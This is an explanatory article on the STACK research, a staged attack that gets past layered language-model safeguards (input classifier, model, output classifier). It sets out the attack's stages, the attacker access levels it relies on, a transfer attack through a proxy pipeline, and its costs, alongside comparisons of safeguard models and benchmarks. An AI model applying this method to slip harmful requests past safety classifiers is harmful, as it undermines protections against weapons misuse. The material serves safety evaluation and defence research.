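# STACK: the staged attack by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute on layered language-model safeguards

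## Layered safeguards and the question STACK asked

STACK, short for "staged attack", is a procedure for getting past the layered safeguards that AI companies put around their language models. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *STACK* and tested it on a defence they built from openly available models. In this defence, one classifier screens requests, a language model answers them, and another classifier screens the answers. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attacker obtains a harmful answer within the allowed tries. On a set of plainly dangerous requests, the standard attacks had a success rate of 0%. The staged attack, which works on the layers one at a time, reached 71%. A version that the researchers developed on a stand-in system and then used on the actual defence reached 33%.

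Five of the eight authors (Ian McKenzie, Oskar Hollinsworth, Tom Tseng, Aaron Tucker and Adam Gleave) worked at FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research. The other three, Xander Davies, Stephen Casper and Robert Kirk, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and that also funded the research. The first version of the paper appeared in June 2025. On 1 July, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) summarised it for a general audience. The authors revised the paper in February 2026, and the conference version, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), came out on 14 March 2026 in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in a special track on AI alignment. The three headline figures are the same in every version. The February revision also reports weaknesses in two commercial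 models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 when the first version appeared.

### From request to answer

Companies train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves much of its knowledge in place, so rewording a refused question can sometimes get an answer. A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request that gets a system to answer it. When Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on a Claude model protected only by refusal training, 86% of them worked.

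A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on many different harmful requests. Safety researchers worry about this kind most because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need reliable, detailed answers at nearly all of them. A jailbreak that works only once, on one question, is of little use to such a person.

Classifiers add protection outside the model. An input classifier scores how harmful a request is before the language model, called the target model, answers it. An output classifier scores the answer before the user receives it. The two classifiers and the target model form a safeguard pipeline. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold for each classifier.

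Suppose the threshold is 0.30 for requests and 0.20 for answers (all numbers in this example are invented). Someone asks how to get a rust stain out of a cotton shirt. The input classifier scores the request 0.02, the target model writes some advice, the output classifier scores the advice 0.01, and the user reads it a moment later without noticing the screening.

Now someone asks how to produce a nerve agent. The input classifier scores the request 0.98, and the pipeline blocks it before it reaches the target model. The user rewords the request until its score drops to 0.22, which is under the threshold. The new wording reaches the target model, which may still refuse because of its training. If the model complies, its answer contains the instructions however harmless the request looks, so the output classifier scores the answer 0.91 and the pipeline blocks it.

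Thresholds also block some harmless requests. A teacher's question about which cleaning products should never be stored together might score 0.34 and go unanswered. The share of harmless requests that the pipeline blocks is its false-refusal rate. Lowering the thresholds stops more attacks but raises this rate, so a claim about a pipeline's security means little without its false-refusal rate.

McKenzie and colleagues state the rule formally. Let $q$ be the request and $m(q)$ the target model's answer. The input classifier's score is $f_q(q)$, with threshold $t_q$, and the output classifier's score is $f_r(m(q))$, with threshold $t_r$. The pipeline returns $m(q)$ when

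$$f_q(q) < t_q \quad \text{and} \quad f_r(m(q)) < t_r$$

and returns an empty text otherwise. In words, the user receives the answer only if both scores fall below their thresholds. The target model's refusals need no term of their own in this rule. A refusal is just another answer, and a harmless one, so it passes the output classifier and reaches the user.

The output classifier in this design takes only the model's answer as input. McKenzie and colleagues chose this because a classifier that also processes the user's request is exposed to any jailbreak that has just got past the input classifier. They expect that commercial pipelines may still include a classifier that takes both the request and the answer, for ambiguous cases.

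The attacker may change the request in any way, but a judge compares the resulting answer with the original request, so the attacker gains nothing by watering a question down until the pipeline answers it. To succeed, the altered request must keep the input score low, draw a harmful and relevant answer from the target model, and keep the output score low.

### Defence in depth and the independence assumption

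Using several safeguards this way is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines its purpose as preventing harm even when one layer fails. The standard illustration is the "Swiss cheese model" of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each barrier is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

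The arithmetic behind the picture is simple. If one layer misses 10% of attacks, a second layer that also misses 10% should let through a tenth of those, which is 1% of the total. A third such layer leaves 0.1%:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the same calculation. If ten techniques each fail a tenth of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single technique that fails once in a hundred. Independence here means that an attack that has passed the first layer is no more likely than any other to pass the second. Dung and Mai point out that if all ten techniques fail in exactly the same cases, the chance of failure stays at 10%.

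Most real stacks fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers that see the same input. If the layers miss shares $a$ and $b$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$ab + \rho\, s_a s_b$$

Here $s_a = \sqrt{a - a^2}$ and $s_b = \sqrt{b - b^2}$ are the standard deviations of the two layers' misses, when a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0.

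If two layers each miss 10%, the share that both miss is 1% when $\rho$ is 0, 5.5% when $\rho$ is 0.5, and 10% when $\rho$ is 1.

Measurements in Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) suggest that the correlation can be large when the layers are of the same kind. Yang tested safeguards that check what AI agents are about to do, such as deleting a database, on 560 actions that ought to be blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, together they would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.43. A judge paired with a list of fixed text-matching rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. The data concern agents' actions, whereas STACK concerns chat, and they cannot show whether the judges share blind spots or whether some actions are hard for any judge to recognise.

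Alotaibi and Ahmed used jailbreaks to attack seven safeguards around two small open models. The safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the overlap in their failures came from the requests themselves, because some harmful answers are easier to get from a model, whatever safeguard it has. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard agreed about as closely as any pair of safeguards did. When the researchers estimated the whole stack's weakness from tests of single layers, the estimates were too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

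Even if the layers were independent, the argument would not account for a deliberate attacker. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains, in a discussion of medical errors, that the holes in Reason's cheese open and close at random and that harm follows when they happen to align. An attacker tries to align them on purpose. The 0.1% figure describes a fixed collection of attacks on three layers, so it doesn't limit what someone can achieve by studying each layer, finding a weakness in it and combining the weaknesses in one message.

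### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known pipeline of this type, and the model for the one in STACK, came from Anthropic in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier that guard a Claude model against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training data is based on a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content is allowed and which is not. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

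To train the classifiers, the researchers had a language model write many requests and answers on both sides of that line. They varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless material from other sources to reduce false refusals. When the rules change, the team can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, which lets it adapt fairly quickly to new threats.

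Chat services show an answer as the model writes it, so a classifier that waited for the full answer would delay the display. Anthropic therefore uses a streaming classifier for outputs. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it predicts whether the full answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Besides its main job, the input classifier is also meant to catch requests that try to get an answer past the output classifier in disguised form. So the two layers partly protect each other, which the simple multiplication doesn't account for.

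Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by human red-teaming, paying people to try to break it. They invited 405 people and estimate that 183 took an active part. The participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though Sharma and colleagues say "over 3,000" because the estimate is very uncertain. None of the 113 reports the participants submitted answered all ten questions. One seemed to, but the researchers traced this to a deployment fault that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. When answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even across all their attempts.

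The researchers also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against partial versions of the system. With refusal training alone, 14% succeeded. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. These results support layering, though they come from a fixed set of prompts.

The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute, while cutting the success rate of Anthropic's machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then opened a similar improved system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

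McKenzie and colleagues object to basing security claims on exercises like these. They accept that human red-teaming may be a good stand-in for attackers of low or medium skill, but argue that a test with a time limit "could severely overestimate system security". The public demonstration gives their objection only limited support. A test that ended on the fifth day would have recorded no successes, but the entrants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them whether their answers were good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out far more slowly, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal service it could have patched them.

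The same doubt applies to automated attacks. Most published jailbreaks target a single model, and few of their inventors planned for classifiers on both sides of it. McKenzie and colleagues ask whether a pipeline that withstands these attacks is robust, or whether the attacks were never designed for more than one layer. To find out, they needed a pipeline they could attack one component at a time, and Anthropic's is proprietary. They therefore built an open one with the same arrangement of classifiers, but without Anthropic's extensive synthetic training data and with models that were probably much smaller than those in commercial use.

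## The open pipeline, the ClearHarm questions and the classifier comparison

The open pipeline's target model was Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter chat model that anyone can download. It can reason at length before it answers, but McKenzie and colleagues switched that mode off. They tested six models as safeguards for it. Four were moderation models, which their developers had trained to recognise harmful text: WildGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, and Google's ShieldGemma. The other two were general chat models, Qwen3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers turned into classifiers with a written prompt. The researchers required each safeguard model to be smaller than the target model, because they expect companies to want screening that adds little cost or delay. The largest has 12 billion parameters.

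Each pipeline used the same safeguard model to check both requests and answers, so its two layers probably shared more blind spots than two unrelated classifiers would. Some moderation models are built to classify an answer together with the request that led to it. The output classifier in this design receives only the answer, so the researchers left the request blank, which may have made those models somewhat less accurate.

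A few-shot-prompted classifier is a general chat model that works from instructions and a few worked examples, without further training. Here the instructions asked whether the information would help someone cause harm, and told the model to disregard any context or intention that the user described. Two examples followed, one harmful and one harmless, each with a short explanation. The model then had to answer yes or no. A language model gives every possible next word a number, called a logit, before it picks one. If $a$ is the logit for "yes" and $b$ the logit for "no", the classifier's score is

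$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b}}$$

The score is 0.5 when the two words are equally likely and approaches 1 as "yes" becomes more certain.

### A false-refusal rate of 15%

To compare the six models on equal terms, the researchers set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. They scored 4,000 harmless requests with the input classifier, had Qwen3-14B answer them, and scored the answers with the output classifier. Many pairs of thresholds give the same overall refusal rate, since a strict input classifier can make up for a lenient output classifier. The researchers chose the pair for which the share blocked by the input classifier alone was closest to the share blocked by the output classifier alone.

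The thresholds for Gemma 2 were about 0.05 for requests and 0.01 for answers, so the pipeline blocked an answer even when Gemma 2 assigned "yes" a probability just above 1%.

The pipeline refuses about one harmless request in seven, a rate that McKenzie and colleagues call "far higher than practical systems could tolerate" in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*. A company that wanted fewer false refusals would have to raise the thresholds for blocking, and the looser pipeline would still let through any attack that succeeds against this one. However, an attack that fails at a 15% false refusal rate might work at 1%.

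Anthropic's commercial classifiers operate far below 15%. The version that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on Claude.ai was followed by one that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The comparison is rough because the harmless requests in STACK were harder than ordinary traffic. Some came from everyday dialogues, but others came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that language models often refuse by mistake. Anthropic's limit was still much tighter on OR-Bench itself, where Sharma and colleagues allowed at most 5% extra refusals when they set the thresholds of their 2025 system.

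### Single-use and dual-use questions

The researchers attacked the pipelines with two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT, a general-purpose set from 2024, has 313 requests about subjects such as illegal goods, violence, hate and disinformation. ClearHarm has 179 requests, all about weapons or malicious code. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues made ClearHarm because they were dissatisfied with sets like StrongREJECT (*ClearHarm*, 2025).

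One of their complaints is that developers reasonably disagree about whether models should answer some of the requests in existing sets, such as those for medical advice, extreme political arguments or graphic violence. If one company's model answers such a request and another's refuses, the difference may be due to policy rather than security.

They also object to dual-use requests, where a legitimate question would get much the same information. One StrongREJECT request is for a program that posts hate speech automatically. Without the mention of hate, it is an ordinary programming question, and the answer serves either purpose. An attack that rewords requests will look powerful on such a set, even though it extracts information the model would give to anyone. No classifier can bring the attack success rate on these requests to zero without also blocking the legitimate versions.

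Hollinsworth and colleagues call a request "single-use" if the information is useful only for attack, so that a model should refuse it in any wording or context. To collect such requests, they asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which kinds of request a chat model should refuse, and chose biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons from its suggestions. In the same conversation, they told it to write examples for each category, leave out dual-use questions, and use the same mix of sentence forms throughout so that the categories would be comparable. They consider the resulting set large enough for testing but too small for training.

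ClearHarm came from one conversation with one model, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe no review by weapons specialists. FAR.AI added specialist review when it built another set, DeepHarm, for its 2026 leaderboard of commercial models' safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a jailbroken DeepSeek model wrote 15 candidate requests on each of 30 topics covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The model then revised them to remove dual-use framing and statements of intent. Three other models rated the candidates, and the researchers selected six per topic, or 180 in all.

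Two specialists then rated each request independently. They judged whether it made technical sense, whether an answer would do harm beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make the request sound innocent without changing its substance. The researchers revised the requests that fell short. They avoided requests that were harmful only because the user stated a bad purpose, since a user can leave the purpose out.

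Even after this work, the specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other fields, because dangerous procedures in those two fields overlap with industrial and educational ones. Chemical and conventional weapons are two of ClearHarm's five categories, so some of its questions may be less strictly single-use than its makers intended.

### What counted as a success

OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored the answers. It classified each answer as a refusal or not, and rated how convincing and how specific it was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer counted as a successful attack only if it was not a refusal and scored 5 on both scales. McKenzie and colleagues found this rule stricter than two alternatives from earlier research, one of which looks for stock refusal phrases.

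The rule does not test accuracy, so a detailed and confident answer could be wrong and still earn full marks. Timm and colleagues do not test accuracy directly either, but they did compare their automatic scoring with human judgements of 600 answers, and the two agreed on 89%. The automatic scoring wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. Those figures apply to a different judge and scoring rule, but they suggest that a strict automatic judge is more likely to miss successes than to count failures as successes.

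The attacker had many tries at each question, and one success was enough. This makes a large difference. If a try works one time in fifty and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 40 tries is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

A success rate of 55% can therefore describe an attack that nearly always fails on any given try.

McKenzie and colleagues ran three published attacks:

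- Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) rewords a request with techniques of persuasion, and had 40 tries per question.
- ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside another task, and had 200 tries.
- Best-of-N makes small random changes to the text, and had 1,000 tries.

None of these attacks adapts its variations to the system's earlier refusals. They also don't depend on how the system is built, so the researchers could use them on both a model on its own and a pipeline.

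### Results with the six safeguard models

The table gives the success rates of PAP that McKenzie and colleagues measured with each safeguard model, and with none.

| Safeguard model | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen3, few-shot-prompted | 33% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
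| Gemma 2, few-shot-prompted | 12% | 0% |

Qwen3-14B's own refusal training was active in every row, but it did almost nothing to stop PAP on ClearHarm. The two Llama Guards and WildGuard helped only moderately. ReNeLLM succeeded on all the ClearHarm questions both with WildGuard as the safeguard and with no safeguard.

McKenzie and colleagues describe PAP as the most effective of the three attacks on StrongREJECT, which is true for every pipeline with classifiers but not for the bare model, where ReNeLLM scored 76% and PAP 65%.

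With Gemma 2 as the safeguard, all three attacks had a success rate of 0% on ClearHarm. None of their combined total of about 222,000 attempts on the 179 questions earned full marks. But the conditions favoured the defence. The pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, the attacks did not adapt, and an answer that scored 4 out of 5 for detail counted as a failed attack, although it might still have helped someone. If the 179 questions were a random sample of all such questions, a true success rate of up to about 1.7% would still be compatible with no successes.

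### Is ClearHarm harder to attack?

Hollinsworth and colleagues introduced ClearHarm as a more challenging set than StrongREJECT, based on internal tests. In an appendix to STACK, McKenzie and colleagues write that the success rates of attacks such as PAP and Best-of-N are "much lower" on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT. Their full results support this only for the better classifiers. Against the bare model, all three attacks succeeded more often on ClearHarm: 99% versus 65% for PAP, 100% versus 76% for ReNeLLM, and 62% versus 25% for Best-of-N.

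Running the three attacks on the six pipelines and the bare model gives 21 comparisons between ClearHarm and StrongREJECT. The success rate was higher on ClearHarm in 12, higher on StrongREJECT in 6 and equal in 3. All 12 come from the bare model, WildGuard and the two Llama Guards. No attack did better on ClearHarm against ShieldGemma or either prompted classifier. In the main text, McKenzie and colleagues describe most of the ready-made safeguards as "especially susceptible" on ClearHarm, which contradicts the appendix.

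They suggest that PAP benefits from dual-use questions because it can make the request and the answer look respectable. This would explain why its success rate fell from 33% to 1% with prompted Qwen3 and from 12% to 0% with Gemma 2. A request with no innocent version stays recognisably harmful after rewording, if the classifier could recognise the original.

The suggestion does not explain why the bare model did worse on ClearHarm, and McKenzie and colleagues offer no other reason. The scoring rule may partly explain it, because an answer to a technical question can easily be specific enough for full marks, whereas propaganda may fall short even when the model has complied completely. This is a guess, and testing it would require the judge's separate marks for each set.

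### Why a prompted model beat ShieldGemma

Google made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 2 (training it further) on examples of the task. The prompted classifier used the same 9-billion-parameter model without that training, and it did better in all six combinations of attack and question set. In four of them the gap was only one or two percentage points, so most of the evidence comes from the PAP attack, which succeeded 12% and 0% of the time on the two question sets against the prompted classifier, compared with 24% and 13% against ShieldGemma. The result surprised McKenzie and colleagues, who do not explain it.

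Prompting alone cannot be the reason, because Qwen3 received the same instructions and examples and did worse than ShieldGemma in four of the six combinations. The researchers write that the success rate against both prompted classifiers "plummets to zero" on ClearHarm, but the rate was exactly zero only for Gemma 2. With Qwen3 as the safeguard, PAP succeeded on 1% of the 179 questions (one or two) and ReNeLLM on 9% (about 16). The remark comes in a discussion of PAP, and 1% is close to zero, but it would mislead a reader who took it to cover all the attacks.

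The prompt's wording may have helped, at least in combination with Gemma 2, because it told the classifier to ignore the user's stated reasons, which persuasion attacks supply. ShieldGemma was trained for general moderation, so the definition of harm it learned may have fit these questions less well.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less responsive to instructions. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 models to detect harmful requests, then gave them similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. The models still answered "yes" to the kinds of harm they had seen in training, although they had answered the question about the user correctly before the training. If ShieldGemma behaves the same way, it would apply Google's definition of harm whatever its prompt said. Martin and Roger did not test ShieldGemma,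 so this too is conjecture.

Their other results are evidence against preferring prompting in general. Training improved the detection of harm. A model trained to spot requests for cyberattacks also got better at recognising dangerous actions by AI agents, with 75% of the improvement seen in a model trained directly on that task. Further training in following ordinary instructions largely removed the fixation on the old question. Anthropic's classifiers are also fine-tuned models, and they withstood far more determined attacks than PAP.

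*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) provides independent evidence for general models. It asked large chat models whether requests were harmful and compared them with specialised products. On undisguised requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Llama Guard 4 caught 70%, while all six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 100%. This agrees with Llama Guard 4's poor results in STACK. It is weaker evidence about ShieldGemma, which the paper did not test. The general models were also far larger than Gemma 2 9B, so size may account for much of the difference.

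The ranking also holds only for a false-refusal rate of 15%. Two classifiers can swap ranks when their thresholds change, and Martin and Roger, who wanted to measure performance under realistic conditions, looked at rates between 0.1% and 10%. Separating the possible causes would require running ShieldGemma with the researchers' prompt, fine-tuning Gemma 2 on weapons questions, and repeating the comparison at a rate that a company could accept. McKenzie and colleagues chose the Gemma 2 pipeline, the strongest they had, as the target for their staged attack.

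## Attacking the layers one at a time

Suppose the input classifier, the target model's refusal training and the output classifier each have a weakness that an attacker finds once in 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who learns only whether the whole message worked must find all three weaknesses at once, which takes about a billion tries ($1{,}000^3$). An attacker who can search for each weakness separately needs about 1,000 tries per layer, or 3,000 in total.

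A fourth layer of the same kind would raise the blind search to a trillion tries, but the staged search to only 4,000. In a staged search, the tries needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying, so the hardest layer accounts for most of the total. If the weaknesses turned up once in 100, once in 1,000 and once in a million tries, the staged search would take about 1,001,100 tries, all but 1,100 of them on the hardest layer.

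The same arithmetic applies to attacks on Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a standard that lets people add a device to a home network with an eight-digit PIN. The last digit is calculated from the other seven, so there are ten million possible PINs. In December 2011 the researcher Stefan Viehböck reported that routers confirm the two halves of the PIN separately. An attacker therefore needs at most 10,000 guesses for the first half and 1,000 for the second, which takes hours.

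Staging saves this much only if the attacker can tell which layer a failed message reached, and only if the separate solutions still work when combined in one message. Pieces of a jailbreak can interfere with each other, unlike the halves of a PIN. Even with some interference, staging could take far fewer tries than attacking all the layers at once. If only one combination in ten worked and the attacker started over each time, the search in the first example would take about 30,000 tries.

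### Three levels of access

McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a pipeline:

- With separable access, the attacker can query each layer on its own.
- With semi-separable access, the attacker can query only the whole pipeline but can tell which layer blocked a request. This is layer feedback.
- With inseparable access, the attacker can query only the whole pipeline and learns nothing about where a request failed.

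Fully separable access to a commercial system would be strange, because someone who could query the target model alone would not need to get past its classifiers. The researchers consider it anyway because companies sometimes offer classifiers as separate services, as OpenAI does with its Moderation API, and because attackers can build a similar pipeline and practise on it.

Layer feedback is more realistic than inseparable access. A classifier's block may produce a fixed message while the target model words its refusals differently each time, and a block at the first layer may come back faster than one at the last. The researchers doubt that a company could remove every such clue, and they call inseparable access "probably unrealistic". They point to timing attacks on RSA encryption, in which attackers learn about a secret key from how long a computer takes to use it.

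Access also varies in how much the attacker learns about a layer's decision. An attacker with weaker access learns only whether a classifier blocked the text, while one with stronger access also sees the classifier's score. That attacker can tell, for example, that a change lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.90, even though the classifier still blocks the text.

### The three stages

In their public summary, McKenzie and colleagues describe STACK as three tasks. The attacker finds text that makes harmful requests look harmless to the input classifier, uses an existing technique to get harmful answers from the target model, and finds text that makes those answers look harmless to the output classifier. For the second task, they used PAP, the persuasion attack from the earlier comparison, which rewords each question separately. The two texts aimed at the classifiers are universal jailbreaks.

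The attacker has to defeat the classifiers in order, from front to back, because a block at an early layer hides what the later layers would have done. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the input classifier blocks 95% of an attacker's messages and the target model refuses 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 reach the target model and only 10 produce an answer that tests the output classifier. Once the attacker has a reliable way past the input classifier, the same 1,000 messages yield about 200 such tests.

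For one question about chemical weapons, the researchers published scores that show what each part contributed. The thresholds were again about 0.05 for requests and 0.01 for answers.

| Version of the request | Input classifier's score | Output classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Reworded with PAP | 0.9998 | 0.9964 |
| Full staged attack | 0.0141 | 0.0019 |

The target model refuses the original request, so its answer scores low. PAP gets the model to answer, but both classifiers flag the result with near certainty. The staged attack brings both scores below their thresholds, and the model still answers.

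Other attacks on more than one layer worked differently from STACK. McKenzie and colleagues note that PRP, from 2024, targeted a model followed by an output classifier, and that an input classifier could easily block its suspicious requests. DualBreach, developed by another group at about the same time as STACK, searches for a single prompt that defeats both the classifier and the model. The search requires direct access to any model it optimises against, so DualBreach's developers trained a stand-in for the classifier.

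### The result with layer feedback

The researchers tested four combinations of jailbreaks on ClearHarm, with 40 tries per question. The best combination succeeded on 71% of the 179 questions. With the same number of tries, PAP alone succeeded on none of them against this pipeline and on 99% against the undefended model. In their closing discussion, McKenzie and colleagues attribute the 71% to "separable" access, but the experiment they describe used semi-separable access.

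The researchers attribute the gap between 71% and 99% to interference. They had developed the pieces mostly one at a time, and the text meant for the classifiers sometimes made the target model's answer less helpful or less relevant. The staged attack also did worse than PAP when they ran both on the target model without any classifiers. The best combination succeeded almost as often with the classifiers on as with them off, so the classifiers stopped few of its attempts directly. Most of the remaining protection came from the extra text interfering with the target model. An attacker who allowed for this interference during the search might do better, so 71% is not an upper limit.

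Interference may also make answers less accurate, but the judge in STACK did not check accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues measured this kind of damage with two other jailbreaks designed to evade classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science problems, but only 32.3% and 49% under the two jailbreaks. Based on the difference between the two jailbreaks, they warn that attackers could probably find others that do less damage.

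The four combinations varied in success even though each piece worked by itself. The reported figure is slightly too high because the best combination was chosen and scored on the same questions, although a real attacker would also keep the best. If the 179 questions were a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. However, the researchers had developed the classifier jailbreaks on StrongREJECT questions, so the result shows that the jailbreaks also work on questions not used in the search.

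The search took 507 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost about $1,000. About 71 of those hours were spent on the input classifier and 436 on the output classifier, where every test required the target model to write an answer first. These figures exclude considerable exploratory work on the method. They also don't account for the risk of getting caught. Developing the attack meant sending the pipeline a great many harmful requests, and a company might monitor for accounts that do this, but nobody was monitoring here.

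In the 2026 revision, the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as target models. The attack was slightly less effective on Llama and Gemma than on the Qwen models, but its success rate stayed above 30% even in the worst case. The researchers changed only the target model, so the results are evidence that the attack does not depend on a quirk of Qwen3-14B, but they do not show how well it would work against stronger classifiers.

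### What 71% within 40 tries means

If all the questions were equally hard and the tries independent, the chance $p$ of success on a single try would satisfy

$$1 - (1 - p)^{40} = 0.71$$

which gives a $p$ of about 3%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), who use the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that it need not hold when an attack adapts or when requests differ in difficulty. PAP does not adapt from one try to the next, so difficulty is the main concern here.

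Suppose instead that every try worked on 71% of the questions and no try worked on the rest. The success rate within 40 tries would be the same, but a single try would work 71% of the time. The 3% figure is the lowest average success rate per try that fits the result, and the real rate could be much higher.

The spread of difficulty also determines how much an attacker gains from more tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the share of questions on which an attacker has not succeeded after $N$ tries. This share shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is small if many questions are almost immune. For STACK, doubling the tries to 80 would raise the success rate to about 92% if all questions were equally hard. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, a value that Feng and colleagues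 use in a simulation, the rate would reach only about 78%. McKenzie and colleagues do not estimate $\alpha$, so neither number is a forecast.

Comparisons between attacks also depend on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that rewrites requests and one that uses fictional scenarios. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points at first, but trailed by 50 points after they changed both the number of answers each attack could collect and the way the rewriting search was organised.

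STACK and PAP both had 40 tries per question, but STACK had more resources overall because that count excludes the requests used to develop its classifier jailbreaks. More tries alone would probably not have made the older attacks succeed, since ReNeLLM and Best-of-N had far more than 40 and still failed on every question. The extra requests helped STACK because feedback from the layers made it possible to improve the jailbreaks.

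### The transfer attack

An attacker without layer feedback can develop the jailbreaks on a stand-in pipeline and then use them on the real one. McKenzie and colleagues built a stand-in whose classifiers were Qwen3 models given a short instruction and no worked examples, then used the resulting attack on the Gemma 2 pipeline, which had a longer prompt. Only the jailbreaks for the classifiers had to transfer, because PAP doesn't have to be prepared against a particular target model. The attack succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm, or about 59 questions, with up to 40 tries per question.

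The search took 15 hours on an H100 and cost about $30. It was so much cheaper partly because the researchers could use the stand-in classifiers' scores, which give more information per test than a yes-or-no result. They could also query the stand-in's output classifier directly, without waiting for a target model to write answers.

The researchers present the result as initial evidence that attackers can design attacks with "no access to the target pipeline", but their experiment used some access. To save time, they chose the best jailbreaks by checking them against the target's individual classifiers, which requires separable access, the most generous of the three levels. An attacker without it might have chosen worse candidates, and the paper gives no success rate for candidates chosen that way.

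The researchers argue that an attacker could avoid this step by trying pairs of jailbreaks on the complete pipeline. They call the choice of pair a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. This is plausible, but it could take many requests. A success rate of 33% within 40 tries corresponds to about 1% per try if all questions are equally hard. Ten candidates for each classifier (an assumed number) would make 100 pairs. Trying each pair 100 times, enough for about one success from the best pair, would take 10,000 requests. A good strategy would drop weak pairs early and need fewer.

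Those requests would go to the real system. McKenzie and colleagues expect the transfer attack to be harder for a company's monitoring to catch because it sends only 40 requests per question. An attacker who had to select the jailbreaks by testing them on the real system would lose part of that advantage. The 33% result supports the narrower claim that jailbreaks developed on one company's open model can work on classifiers built from another's. Both were general chat models that answered a yes-or-no question about harm, so the result is weaker evidence about classifiers trained on private data.

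### Differences from commercial pipelines

The attack was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, partly because the classifiers were small and lacked the synthetic training data that Anthropic uses. McKenzie and colleagues expect their qualitative findings to hold for stronger pipelines. Staging gives some support for this, because a better classifier lengthens the search for its own weakness, but the layers' difficulties still do not multiply. That search could nevertheless become too long for an attacker to complete, and the experiments do not measure how quickly the required effort grows as classifiers improve.

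The 15% false-refusal rate had the opposite effect, because the same classifiers would have been easier to beat at a lower, more practical rate. The data don't show which effect is larger. McKenzie and colleagues also used only English questions about weapons, and they caution that performance might differ in other languages or for other kinds of harm.

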